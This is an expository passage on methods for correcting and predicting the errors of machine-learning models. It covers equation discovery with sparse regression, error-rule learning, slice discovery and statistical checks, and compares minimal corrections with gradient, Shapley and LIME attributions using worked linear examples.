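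In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) attach what they call an AI error corrector to an existing classifier. The corrector accepts or rejects each of the classifier's answers but doesn't supply new ones, so it is an error predictor.

For each class, they collect the cases that the classifier assigned to that class and separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They then look for a direction in the network's activations along which the two groups lie apart, and reject any new case that falls on the wrong side of a threshold. If the threshold catches a fraction Δ of M known errors, the chance of catching a new error is at least

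(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the user can pick the ε that gives the best guarantee. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, but it does require choosing the direction without looking at those M errors. In their experiment, Tyukin and colleagues had too little data to follow this rule.

The method was tested on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a neural network sorted into five types. According to the test figures, the network alone was right on about 42% of 887 images. The corrector accepted only 157 of the network's answers, of which 108 (69%) were right. It rejected about 90% of the wrong answers and about 71% of the right ones.

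Tyukin and colleagues list many sources of such errors, including noisy measurements, too few examples and changes in the data over time. Their method is the same whatever the source, and they don't try to interpret the directions it finds.

### Recovering a missing term

Corrections can reveal much more when the primary model is a set of equations that scientists wrote themselves. Mojgani, Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh (2021), in *Discovery of interpretable structural model errors*, tested this on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos:

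∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

The three terms on the right are convection, anti-diffusion (which makes the system unstable) and hyperdiffusion (which stabilises it). Mojgani and colleagues used the full equation to generate observations. They then made nine faulty versions of it, some with a term missing and others with wrong coefficients or an extra term.

Their method, MEDIDA, starts a faulty model from an observed state and runs it for a single time step. Subtracting its prediction from the next observation and dividing by the length of the step gives the error in the model's rate of change at every point. MEDIDA then tries to write this error as a sum of a few terms, chosen from products of powers of u and its derivatives. It chooses them with a sparse regression, which discards terms whose coefficients are too uncertain.

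When a term was missing, the regression restored it with a coefficient close to the true value of 1: 0.97 for convection, 0.99 for anti-diffusion and 1.02 for hyperdiffusion. Across all nine models, the overall error in the coefficients fell below 2%, and ten snapshots of the system worked almost as well as a thousand. Adding 1% noise to the observations ruined the results unless Mojgani and colleagues first cleaned the data with an ensemble Kalman filter, which blends noisy observations with many short forecasts. Biparva and colleagues envisioned this kind of search for their ideal gas corrections.

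Mojgani, Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Interpretable structural model error discovery from sparse assimilation increments*, moved on to a simplified two-layer model of a turbulent atmosphere. They made 12 faulty versions and gave the regression 85 candidate terms. With complete observations, it corrected 11 of the 12. In one version, they had replaced the correct formula for drag at the ground with a wrong one. The regression removed the wrong formula and restored the right one, with a coefficient within 0.6% of the true value.

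The method failed in one case, when the missing term was hyperdiffusion. Without this term, a long simulation becomes unstable, but its effect over one time step is so small that ordinary numerical errors can hide it. Mojgani and colleagues point out that any method that works from short-term corrections would fail here. A small residual therefore doesn't show that a missing process is unimportant.

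### Why recovery is possible there

In these experiments, the equation is both the primary model and the process that produces its output. If the equation lacks a term that the real system has, the missing term causes the error. Researchers can then look for the cause by running a regression on a list of candidate terms, and a physicist can add the term it selects to the equation.

The experimenters also know what is already in the model. In the drag example, the correction cancels one formula and adds another. Anyone who can read the model can see that it contains the cancelled formula, and so that it had the wrong drag law. An opaque network with the same outputs would need the same correction, but nobody could tell whether it had used the wrong drag law or gone wrong in some other way. Reading Model B's formula would likewise show its deduction for the suburbs.

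Where the experimenters measure the error also matters. *Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) distinguishes between learning the error in a model's rates of change, which gives a term to add to the equations, and learning the error in its final output, which only adjusts the solution. MEDIDA learns the error in the rates and uses a single time step so that errors don't have time to grow and mix.

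Mojgani and colleagues acknowledge that the list of candidate terms has to be good enough. In their tests, the list contained the right terms because they had chosen the true equation themselves. If the right term were missing, the regression could still return a combination of wrong terms that fits fairly well.

Scientists rarely have complete observations either. *Data assimilation and discrepancy modeling with shallow recurrent decoders* (Bao and Kutz, 2025) gives the example of nuclear reactors, where a simulation may track 20 interacting quantities but sensors on the walls measure only one or two. Bao and Kutz train a network on simulations to reconstruct the whole state from a few sensors, adjust it to fit real readings, and then use sparse regression to search for missing terms. In a test on a damped Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the adjustment cut the error by about a factor of ten.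 The approach assumes that patterns learned from the faulty simulation can still describe reality, and Bao and Kutz concede that it fails when reality differs too much from those patterns.

Researchers also use equation searches where nobody knows the right formula. Many ocean models, for example, are too coarse to represent eddies. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) recounts how Zanna and Bolton applied sparse regression to high-resolution simulations to find a formula for the effect of eddies on larger currents. A review, *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), describes similar work on cloud cover. Researchers have to judge such formulas by how well they perform, because there is no true coefficient to compare against. Zanna and Bolton compared theirs with a neural network and with a formula derived from theory.

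### Errors that observations can't identify

Weather centres have long used corrections to diagnose their models. At regular intervals, they adjust the latest forecast towards new observations, and this adjustment is called the *analysis increment*. If the increments keep cooling the forecast, the model probably runs too warm. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, worked out what the average increment measures when the model adds the same bias b at every step.

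Suppose a model has one variable, any error in its state halves between observations, and each adjustment moves the forecast halfway towards the observation. By Bach's formula, the average increment is −⅔b, which has the right sign to correct the model's bias b but is too small. Subtracting the estimated bias from the model removes two thirds of b. Each further run and correction removes two thirds of the remaining bias, which therefore approaches zero.

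This works only for errors that show up in the observations. Bach proves that repeating the correction removes all the bias that the observations can reveal. When the model's equations are linear, no other method can identify the remaining bias from the same observations.

Faulty instruments also make the average correction harder to interpret. In the same example, a thermometer that reads 1 degree too warm produces the same average correction as a model that adds a cold error of half a degree at each step. That average can't show whether the model or the thermometer is at fault, even though the model's equations are open to inspection. Statisticians study related ambiguities under the name *model discrepancy*.

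### How much of an error is correctable

Even without known equations, an output corrector can help distinguish a model's mistakes from gaps in its input. Pham and colleagues study models that combine several kinds of input, or *modalities*, such as sound, video and text, when some of these are missing during use. Their *Bayes gap* is the difference between the frozen model's prediction and the best possible prediction from the remaining inputs. Correction can close this gap, but it can't remove the uncertainty that even the best prediction would have.

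An experiment on artificial classification problems with known true probabilities demonstrated the difference. The frozen model's accuracy stayed near 65% while the share of error caused by model bias, rather than by ambiguous inputs, varied. Correction raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when bias caused most of the error, but did not raise it when ambiguity did. Two models with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how much of their error can be corrected.

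For real models, the system finds labelled cases that resemble the inputs still available, averages their labels and blends the result with the frozen model's prediction. This raised a standard accuracy score from 0.563 to 0.753 for a model that recognises human activities from body sensors, some of which had failed. It raised accuracy only from 0.680 to 0.690 for a model that recognises emotions. The system applies a correction only when it predicts an improvement, but on average 17% to 32% of the corrections it applied, depending on the benchmark, made the prediction noticeably worse.

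If a correction works on new data, the remaining inputs must have contained information that the frozen model didn't use properly. A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the corrector may have had too few examples. On a dataset for judging sentiment in videos, one version of the system gained nothing from 960 labelled examples but 2.9 points from all 3,483.

### One-sentence corrections for robots

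In robotics, the output is a movement, and a person watching can often see what is wrong with it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested two frozen models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set. Both models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. One annotator sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups.

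| Failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle bowl in the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

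Kwon and colleagues argue that a simple correction can repair only execution misalignment, because in the other groups of failures the robot has the wrong target or no complete plan. A person watches a failure and writes a one-sentence correction, such as an instruction to move down more during the first half-second. A language model turns the sentence into a push with a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds it to the robot's own movements.

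Retrying failed attempts with these corrections succeeded in 65 of 139 cases on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on the unfamiliar ones. The experiment did not include retries without corrections, so some of these successes may have been luck. A correction can also do harm. When Kwon and colleagues applied one to all 50 attempts at a task with a microwave, it fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures.

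The simulation experiments tested corrections only on tasks whose failures the annotator had already attributed to execution misalignment, so they can't show whether correction would have helped with other kinds of failure. The real-robot trials are a better test of which failures correction can fix. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with and without correction. The useful information in the corrections also seems to have come from a person. When a language model watched the same simulated failures and wrote its own corrections, it fixed none of them in up to ten attempts.

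In the real-robot experiments, Kwon and colleagues knew what had caused the failures because they had moved the robot's base. The arm then missed grasps, and corrections raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. But they note that a new camera position or table height can also make a grasp a few centimetres too shallow. The same correction could repair the grasp in each case, so its success doesn't show whether the base, the camera position or the table height had changed.

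## What does a model that predicts the errors reveal?

Predicting whether an answer is wrong is simpler than predicting how far off it is, as an output corrector must, so an error predictor can sometimes be a short list of rules that anyone can read. These rules describe the cases, not the activations that a probe uses, so they can give evidence about the cause of the errors only through the kinds of cases they pick out.

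### Turning right and wrong answers into rules

Engineers run the primary model on labelled cases outside its training set and mark each answer right or wrong. They describe the cases by features that people understand, such as the length of a question or the time of day in a photograph. Then they train a readable second model, such as a decision tree, to predict from these features whether each answer was marked right or wrong, and check its rules on cases they held back.

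Suppose a model names the animal in 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong. The second model finds a rule that picks out the night photos.

| | Photos | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Day | 920 | 60 | 6.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The rule covers 8% of the photos and 40% of the errors, so the error rate at night is five times the overall rate. Still, the model gets half of the night photos right, and 60 of its 100 errors are on photos taken in daylight.

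A surrogate model trained on the same photos would learn something different, because it imitates all of the primary model's answers. It might learn that the primary model answers "wolf" for any dark shape with pointed ears, whether the animal is a wolf or a dog. An error rule also depends on the labels treated as correct. If someone fixed mistakes in those labels, the error rule could disappear, while the primary model and its surrogate stayed the same.

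Some error predictors give no readable reasons for their predictions. One example is the neural network that Han and Zhang (2024) trained in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* to look at an image and predict whether another network would misclassify it. One branch imitates the other network's class scores, as a surrogate would, and a second branch predicts whether that network's answer is right. Their best version was 78% accurate on test sets where half of the other network's answers were wrong. They also found that a predictor trained on one network's errors could predict another's, which suggests that it had partly learned which images are hard for any network.

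### What the early rules found

Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, studied a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews and used to label tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative. It labelled only 60% of 11,664 tweets correctly. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the classifier's errors from features such as emotion words, questions, thanks, and mentions of times or organisations.

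They then ranked test tweets by how likely the forest thought it was that the classifier had got them wrong. Of the top 50, 38 were errors, compared with 37 when they ranked the tweets by the classifier's own uncertainty. The gap was widest in the top 40, where the forest's ranking contained about 33 errors and the uncertainty ranking about 30. The forest was therefore barely better at finding errors, and its main advantage is that a reader can understand its features.

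A random forest is too big to read directly, so Misra and colleagues list the features that contributed most. Mentions of time are among them. In one error, the classifier labeled a tweet from someone who had been on hold for 90 minutes as neutral. The classifier may never have learned that a long wait is bad, because film reviewers rarely complain about waiting on the phone. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking doesn't test it or even show whether mentioning a time makes an error more or less likely.

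Gao and colleagues learned explicit rules, which do show the direction. For ViLBERT, their features included the words of the question and of the correct answer, a caption, the objects in the picture, and more general terms, such as "edible fruit" for both apples and lemons. The algorithm searches for rules under which at least 60% of the cases are errors, removes the errors they cover, and repeats up to 50 times. It then drops any rule under which fewer than 60% of the cases are errors in a held-out tenth of the data.

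This produced 404 rules for ViLBERT, which together cover 14.1% of its errors. For RoBERTa, a language model that answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life, 81 rules cover 60.8%. Gao and colleagues prefer a few precise rules to many loose ones, which is sensible if people are going to read them. But the rules miss about six in seven of ViLBERT's errors, so they are a very incomplete account of its weaknesses.

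One of the RoBERTa rules covers questions whose correct answer names an American state, 70% of which RoBERTa gets wrong. When asked which state Mammoth Cave is in, for example, it chose West Virginia instead of Kentucky. Gao and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa lacked knowledge of certain topics and trained it further on Wikipedia sentences about them. Its test score rose from 72.1% to 72.45%. Such a small gain is weak support for their conclusion, and they don't report a comparison with Wikipedia sentences on other topics. The rule also depends on the correct answer, so nobody could use it to flag a new question before knowing the answer.

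### Comparing a case with its neighbours

When the primary model predicts a number, the useful thing to know is how large the error is likely to be. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, designed a reliability score for a retailer that wanted to know when to believe its sales forecasts. The method discards the 10% of training cases with the largest errors and finds the remaining ones that most resemble the new case. The default score is

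R = −(0.5·d₁ + 0.5·d₂)

Here d₁ is the average distance from the new case to these neighbours, and d₂ is the gap between the prediction and the neighbours' average true value. A score far below zero means the training data contain no similar cases, or the prediction is far from the true values in similar cases.

A plot shows which of the two it is. In one example, a shop has a much larger floor area and advertising budget than its nearest neighbours, yet the model forecasts similar sales for all of them. De Bie and colleagues infer that the shop's true sales are probably higher than the forecast.

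De Bie and colleagues tested the score in 117 combinations of model and dataset, including some with data unlike the training data, some with overfitted models and some with underfitted ones. Lower scores went with larger errors in every combination, with an average correlation of −0.56, although in a few it was close to zero. The score worked about equally well for all three kinds of fault, so a low score doesn't identify the fault. They also showed plots to 41 data scientists and analysts, and between 68% and 83% correctly explained why a prediction looked reliable or unreliable. However, the correct explanation was about the neighbours, not what had gone wrong in the model.

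Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the prediction wrong?*, also look at neighbours but try to name the cause. They study only two-class classifiers that underfit, meaning they do poorly even on their training data. Their second model, a decision tree, gives an error one of two diagnoses. "Weak model" means a more powerful classifier could have got the case right. "Data mixed-up" means the classes overlap around that case, so the remedy is better features. Under a typical rule, the tree diagnoses a weak model when the misclassified case is clearly closer to its neighbours with the same true label than to those with the other label.

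To train the tree, Zhou and colleagues needed errors whose cause they already knew, so they made some:

1. They removed every case that a strong classifier got wrong, and repeated this until almost none were left.
2. They trained a deliberately weak classifier on the cleaned data and labelled its errors "weak model".
3. They deleted some of the most informative features, trained a strong classifier on the rest, and labelled its errors "data mixed-up".

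They did this for eight datasets. When they trained the tree on four and tested it on the others, its average precision ranged from 77% to 96% across its three labels (the two causes and "correct prediction"). The tree can therefore recognise these two causes in data it hasn't seen. But the first step removes many of the errors that occur naturally. For a dataset of Spotify songs, it removed 44% of the songs with one type of classifier and 55% with the other. Mislabelled songs were probably among them, and the tree has no category for a wrong label, so it would have to attribute those errors to the model or the features.

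### Finding groups first or names first

Researchers developed *slice discovery* partly because rules need features, and most collections of photographs come without any. A slice is a group of cases that share some property, and an error slice is one where the model does unusually badly. Domino, a 2022 method, uses a neural network to place images in a feature space, where images the network treats as similar are close together. It groups images in that space on which the model makes similar mistakes, then searches for a phrase that matches each group.

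Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, argue that this order produces poor descriptions, because images close together in the feature space may have little in common that a person could name. They checked this on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. Two faces that shared at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if shared attributes made no difference to distance.

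PRIME therefore starts by using a tagging model to list what is in each picture. It then tries every combination of up to four tags, and keeps a combination if the primary model's accuracy drops sharply on images with those tags and removing any one of the tags gives an easier group. One classifier recognised 86% of apes overall but only 42% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". On new images, its accuracy was about 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with two of them, and 69% to 73% with one.

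Rezaei and colleagues also gave descriptions of hard and easy groups to an image generator, and the classifier did worse on the pictures of the hard groups. This is a better test than counting errors again in similar photographs, but they had adjusted the generator to the same dataset, so its pictures may include other details that usually accompany the tags. The tags can also mislead because, as they acknowledge, "white" may refer to the background instead of the animal.

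### Language models that write the descriptions

More recent methods use language models to suggest what a group of errors has in common. *HiBug2* (2025) says that large models that handle both images and text have made it practical to tag first, but warns that the tags can be poor and the combinations too many. For example, 100 tags produce about four million combinations of up to four tags.

In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes ways in which an object detector might fail. The method combines these proposals with descriptions of regions in actual images, then tests the resulting hypotheses statistically. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person judges whether particular errors of a toxicity classifier belong to the same group, and the method uses the answers to refine the group.

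*FailureAtlas* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the difficulty of isolating the factor behind a failure in a fixed dataset. If every night photo in a collection also shows a forest, counting failures cannot separate the effects of darkness and forest. *FailureAtlas* studies text-to-image models, so it can write new prompts to explore where they fail.

Fluent descriptions can still be wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that a separate language model has no connection to how the primary model reached its answer and may add biases of its own. When a classifier mistook one group of women for men, Domino described the group as "man" and another method described it as "native", neither of which would help an engineer find the problem.

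### Patterns that arise by chance

Anyone who tries enough descriptions will find one that seems to fit the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS and tests it on errors made by Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. JANUS takes a list of yes-or-no properties and calculates how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each one. It then randomly shuffles each property's labels among the cases and recalculates the difference. These shuffled properties, or decoys, show how large a difference chance alone can produce. To pass the check, an unshuffled property must exceed a threshold set from the decoys on about half of the data, then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the rest.

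In the first experiment, the model had to find a code in a document full of tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project name to the code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains of lookups.

On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, it confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested. SliceLine, an older search method, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where the overall rate was 51%. An engineer might easily have taken these groups for discoveries. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, examples with many named entities had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in one part of the data, but only 5 points lower in the rest.

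The errors may still follow patterns, even though none were confirmed. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. Repantis and colleagues also found that a standard statistical test did as well as the decoys on the real data and gave fewer false alarms when there was nothing to find. Correcting for the number of descriptions tried and then checking the remaining ones on fresh data matter more than using decoys.

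Repantis and colleagues stress that even a confirmed pattern is only an association. The table experiment gives better evidence than most because they wrote the questions and set the number of lookups themselves, so the extra lookups very probably do make the model fail more often. But the experiment doesn't show what the model does when it fails. In one case, the model returned the result of the first lookup instead of the last. It may have stopped early, or followed the whole chain and then copied the wrong entry.

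### From "fails at night" to a cause

Even if the night rule for the animal photos passes all of these checks, at least four causes would produce the same error counts. The engineer would need to do more than count errors to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness hides the animal | Darken daytime photos that the model gets right | The model starts to get them wrong |
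| The training data had few night photos | Retrain with more night photos | Night errors become rarer |
| People mislabelled the night photos | Have someone else check the labels | Many of the "errors" turn out to be correct |
| Night photos show harder species | Compare the same species by day and by night | The difference mostly disappears |

If 30 of the 40 night errors were labelling mistakes and the other labels were right, the true error rate at night would be 10 in 80, or 12.5%, with no change to the model. The darkening test can show that darkness affects this model but not why, because a model that had seen few dark photos in training would also fail on darkened ones.

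The rules that Gao and colleagues found for ViLBERT's errors led them to several different causes. Some rules pointed to problems with the model and others to problems with the scoring. Another rule covers questions about how things taste or smell, such as what a city smells like, and has an error rate of 100%. Gao and colleagues think most of these are bad questions to ask about a picture. All of the rules have the same form, and the researchers could tell the causes apart only by reading the examples.

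Konforti and colleagues get closer to a cause by working with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and use them to answer. Their method, CB-SLICE, groups errors by the model's concept predictions. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The model still classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone, though the obvious explanation, doesn't seem to account for the errors on the rest. In one group that it got wrong, the model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

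The method can also separate faults in different parts of a model. In another experiment, the model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it misread a 3 as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, so the part of the model that adds had few uncoloured pairs to learn from, and the errors in this second group were on uncoloured pairs. A rule about the input could pick out both groups, but it couldn't show that the first error came from reading and the second from adding.

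This still doesn't explain why the 3 looked like a 2, and ordinary networks have no layer of named concepts to inspect. CB-SLICE also describes each group by the concepts that most affect which group an image falls into. Correcting those concepts might not fix the answer, so an engineer would still have to try it.

Engineers can use an error predictor to decide when a model should abstain without knowing what causes its errors, as long as the rule uses only information available before the answer is known. If they send every night photo to a person for checking, they review 80 photos and cover 40 of the 100 recorded errors, whether the cause is darkness or a shortage of training examples. They have a weaker case for ignoring the cause when they collect data, because choosing what to collect already assumes one. More night photos would help if the model had seen too few of them, but not if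 the same people kept mislabelling them.

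## How do corrections differ from attribution and surrogate explanations?

Engineers usually explain a single wrong answer with an attribution or a surrogate model. Unlike training a corrector, computing either one doesn't require the right answers. A classifier with two features is small enough to compare the methods by hand.

The classifier computes the score

s(x) = 3·x1 + x2 − 2

and assigns a case to the positive class if the score is above zero. For the case (0.4, 0.3) the score is 1.2 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.5. The true class is positive, so the classifier is wrong.

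### Gradients, Shapley values and LIME

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists the slope of the score for each feature:

∇s(x) = (∂s/∂x1, ∂s/∂x2) = (3, 1)

The gradient shows how much the score would change if one feature changed slightly. Because this classifier is linear, the gradient is the same for every case, including those the classifier gets right.

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, explain why the score differs from that of a reference input. Take an average input of (0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 0, so that the values have to account for a difference of −0.5. The method starts from the average input, switches the features one at a time to their values in the actual case, and records how the score changes. Since the changes can depend on the order, it averages over all orders. For n features, the value of feature i is

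φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the case's values and the rest have their average values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, switching x1 first takes the score from 0 to −0.3, and switching it second takes the score from −0.2 to −0.5. Both changes are −0.3, so the Shapley value of x1 is −0.3. The Shapley value of x2 is −0.2. In a linear model, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times its difference from the average.

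LIME fits a surrogate model around one case. It generates many variations z of the case, runs the primary model f on them, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, by minimising

Σ_z π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance from the case x, so variations close to x get more weight. σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. The result is the simple model that behaves most like the primary model near this case. Here the score is linear, so without the penalty LIME recovers slopes of 3 and 1. With a curved model, the slopes would depend on σ.

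### Where attributions and corrections disagree

The smallest correction is the smallest change to the input that raises the score to zero, and a slightly larger change gives the right answer. To reach zero, three times the change in x1 plus the change in x2 must equal 0.5. Many changes meet this condition, and which one is smallest depends on the penalty.

| | x1 | x2 | Share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
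| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Shapley values | −0.3 | −0.2 | 60% |
| Smallest correction, squared penalty | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Smallest correction, absolute-value penalty | 0.167 | 0 | 100% |

All four methods rank x1 first because its weight is three times as large as x2's. With the squared penalty, the correction spreads the change across the features in proportion to their weights. The absolute-value penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of change in any feature, so the correction with the smallest penalty changes only the feature that raises the score fastest. Shapley values also depend on how far each feature is from its average. Here x2 is twice as far below average as x1, which narrows x1's lead.

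The ranking does change for the case (0.5, 0). The score is again −0.5, so the smallest corrections are the same as before. But x1 is now exactly average, so its Shapley value is 0 and x2's is −0.5. Both results are true of the classifier. This case scores below the average case because x2 is low, and raising x1 is the smallest change that fixes the answer. An engineer who treated either result as the cause of the error could spend a long time on the wrong feature.

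Neither result identifies what is wrong with the classifier. Changing its constant from −2 to −1.4 would raise the first case's score to 0.1 and make the answer right, but so would keeping the constant and changing the weight of x2 to 3. The attributions and corrections in the table are the same whichever is the real fault, because they depend only on the classifier as it is, the case and the label.

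### Why the smallest correction follows the gradient

Suppose a linear classifier has a score s_c(x) = w_c·x + b_c for each class c, and chooses class j when the true class is k. Let m be the lead of the wrong class, s_j(x) − s_k(x). A change δ closes the gap when

(w_k − w_j)·δ = m

The product on the left can't be larger than the length of w_k − w_j times the length of δ, and it reaches that maximum only when the two point in the same direction. The shortest δ that closes the gap is therefore

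δ = m·(w_k − w_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖²

as long as no third class overtakes both. But w_k − w_j is also the gradient of the score difference s_k − s_j. In the two-feature example, this gradient is (3, 1), its squared length is 10 and m is 0.5, so the correction is 0.05 times the gradient.

An unconstrained correction of a linear model gives the same information about the features as the model's gradient attribution, plus a step size. The step size measures how narrowly the classifier missed the right answer, which may be worth knowing.

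Nonlinear models are different. Change the example so that the classifier ignores x1 below 0.5:

s(x) = 3·max(x1, 0.5) + x2 − 2

The case (0.4, 0.3) now scores −0.2. Its gradient is (0, 1) and its Shapley values are 0 and −0.2, so both are zero for x1. Yet the smallest correction under the squared penalty is still (0.15, 0.05), which raises x1 past 0.5, the point above which it affects the score. Correcting the case by raising x2 alone would take a larger change, 0.2.

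For a smooth boundary, the smallest correction points along the gradient at the corrected input, which in a nonlinear model can differ from the gradient at the original input. The smallest correction can therefore reveal behaviour that a local attribution misses, but the search has to find it. A search that starts at this case and follows the gradient will never change x1 and will only raise x2 to 0.5. A network trained on many cases might learn the smaller correction from cases where x1 is already above 0.5, but this isn't guaranteed.

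### Small corrections and adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Searching for a small correction is the same problem with right and wrong swapped. Attackers often limit the largest change to any single feature. Measured that way, the smallest correction in the two-feature example is (0.125, 0.125), which changes both features equally, so they can no longer be ranked by how much they change.

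When a model has many features, tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in its score. Moving every feature by η in whichever direction raises a linear score increases that score by η·Σ|wᵢ|. If an image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.5, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 3.92. Nobody would notice the change in the image, but it could easily flip the answer.

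Such a change depends on the model's weights and flips its output, so it is faithful in a narrow sense, but a person sees only noise in it. If a model is so sensitive that faint noise can correct most of its errors, the success of a small correction is poor evidence of what caused any particular error.

### Corrections that have to look real

Designers make corrections readable by restricting them to changes that resemble real data. This also brings in information that doesn't come from the primary model. Add a third feature to the linear example, x3, with a weight of zero. Suppose all three features vary equally, x3 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and x2 is unrelated to either. A penalty that allows for these correlations is

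δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The penalty is lower when features change together in the way they usually do. With w for the weights (3, 1, 0), the smallest correction is now

δ = m·Σw / (wᵀΣw) = (0.15, 0.05, 0.12)

The realistic correction changes x3 more than twice as much as x2, although the classifier ignores x3. The gradient for x3 is zero, so here the attribution is the more faithful explanation and the correction is misleading.

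Something similar happens to the Tutor's redrawn digits. Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives each pixel's response to each of the numbers in the autoencoder's code. For small changes, the step in the code that most favours 0 over 9 changes the image by a multiple of

JJᵀ(w₀ − w₉)

The classifier contributes only its gradient, w₀ − w₉, and JJᵀ comes entirely from the decoder.

### Attributing the loss

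Corrections have an advantage over ordinary attributions because they use the true label, but attribution can use it too when applied to the loss instead of the score. When the true class is positive, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. This loss is 0.693 for the average input and 0.974 for the case (0.4, 0.3). Shapley values divide the increase of 0.281 between the features, giving 0.169 to x1 and 0.112 to x2.

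If the true class were negative, the classifier would be right about the same case. The loss would be log(1 + e^s), and its Shapley values would be −0.131 and −0.088, because both features reduce the loss. The ordinary Shapley values are −0.3 and −0.2 whichever class is true, so they don't show whether a feature misled the classifier or led it to the right answer.

The gradient of the loss is also closely related to the correction. For the misclassified case, the gradient is −0.62 times (3, 1), so the loss falls fastest along (3, 1), which is also the direction of the smallest correction. A simple adversarial attack moves in the opposite direction to increase the loss.

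Attributing the loss to a feature doesn't show that the classifier treated that feature wrongly. If most positive cases have a high x1, a classifier should lower the score when x1 is low, and it will sometimes misclassify a positive case whose x1 is unusually low. The attribution would then assign the loss to x1, even though the classifier's weight on x1 may be the best available.

### Explaining large forecasting errors

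Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, found a limit of ordinary attribution while working with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. Their primary model used 45 features to forecast monthly sales for the company's shops. They used LIME to list the five most important features for each forecast, and the lists hardly differed between large errors and reasonable forecasts. Advertising costs, for example, had a frequency of 18.8% for large errors and 18.7% for reasonable forecasts. This is unsurprising given the linear example, where the slopes are the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

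They designed a method that explains only large errors. It counts an error as large if it exceeds

Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of the errors are below Q₁ and three quarters are below Q₃. For each large error, the method takes the five features that LIME ranks highest and replaces them one at a time with random values from the range that is normal among reasonable forecasts. It runs the model on each altered version and keeps those whose forecast is close enough to the shop's actual sales. The analyst then sees a reasonable range for each feature, which is the average among the kept versions plus or minus one standard deviation, and whether sales rise or fall with the feature. In one example, a shop had a floor area of about 2,014 and the reasonable range was 972 to 1,725. Its other four features were also above their ranges.

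The method corrects the inputs by giving ranges of values. It changes the floor area but holds the shop's actual sales fixed, so it finds inputs that would have led the model to predict this shop's sales correctly. A real shop with a smaller floor would probably have different sales, and the model might be just as wrong about them.

Lucic and colleagues assume that large errors come from unusual feature values. They found that all five features were outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors and 24% of the reasonable forecasts. But only 4% of all forecasts had large errors, so by these figures about 92% of the forecasts with five unusual values were reasonable, and unusual values can't be the whole explanation.

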